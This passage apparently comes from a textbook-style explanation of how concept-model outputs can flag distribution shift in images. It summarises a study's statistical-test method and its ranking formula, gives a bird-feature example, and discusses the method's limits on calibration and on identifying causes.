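Concept outputs can also help people notice that the images have changed. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, compare the distribution of each concept's outputs on original images with that on a batch of new ones. If a statistical test finds a significant difference for any concept, the method reports a shift. It then ranks the concepts by their share of the total test statistic:

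$$\text{score}_i = \frac{t_i}{\sum_j t_j}$$

If the statistics for wing colour, breast colour and bill shape are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, wing colour gets a score of 0.75, so people know where to look. Neither step needs labels for the new images.

Wijaya and colleagues tested the method on two synthetic datasets of simple shapes. When they changed the size or position of the shapes, the method detected the shift and ranked the changed property highest. A detector based on an ordinary classifier's predicted classes missed these shifts, and one based on its class probabilities found them only in some cases with large batches. The classifier had learned to recognise the shape whatever its size, so its outputs contained little information about size.

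The study measured how reliably the method detects shifts, not whether the classifier's confidence had become wrong. The method can raise an alarm when size changes, even though an ordinary classifier that ignores size may remain perfectly calibrated. It also raises no alarm if yellow birds are as common in a new region as before but are now mostly finches, although the warbler model's confidence is then badly wrong.

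An alarm also does not show what caused the shift. The average output for "yellow wing" falls if yellow birds become rarer, but also if a new camera dulls the colour. The concept probabilities may still be right in the first case, but they are too low in the second. Checking the concepts by hand in a small random sample of the new photographs can distinguish the two cases.
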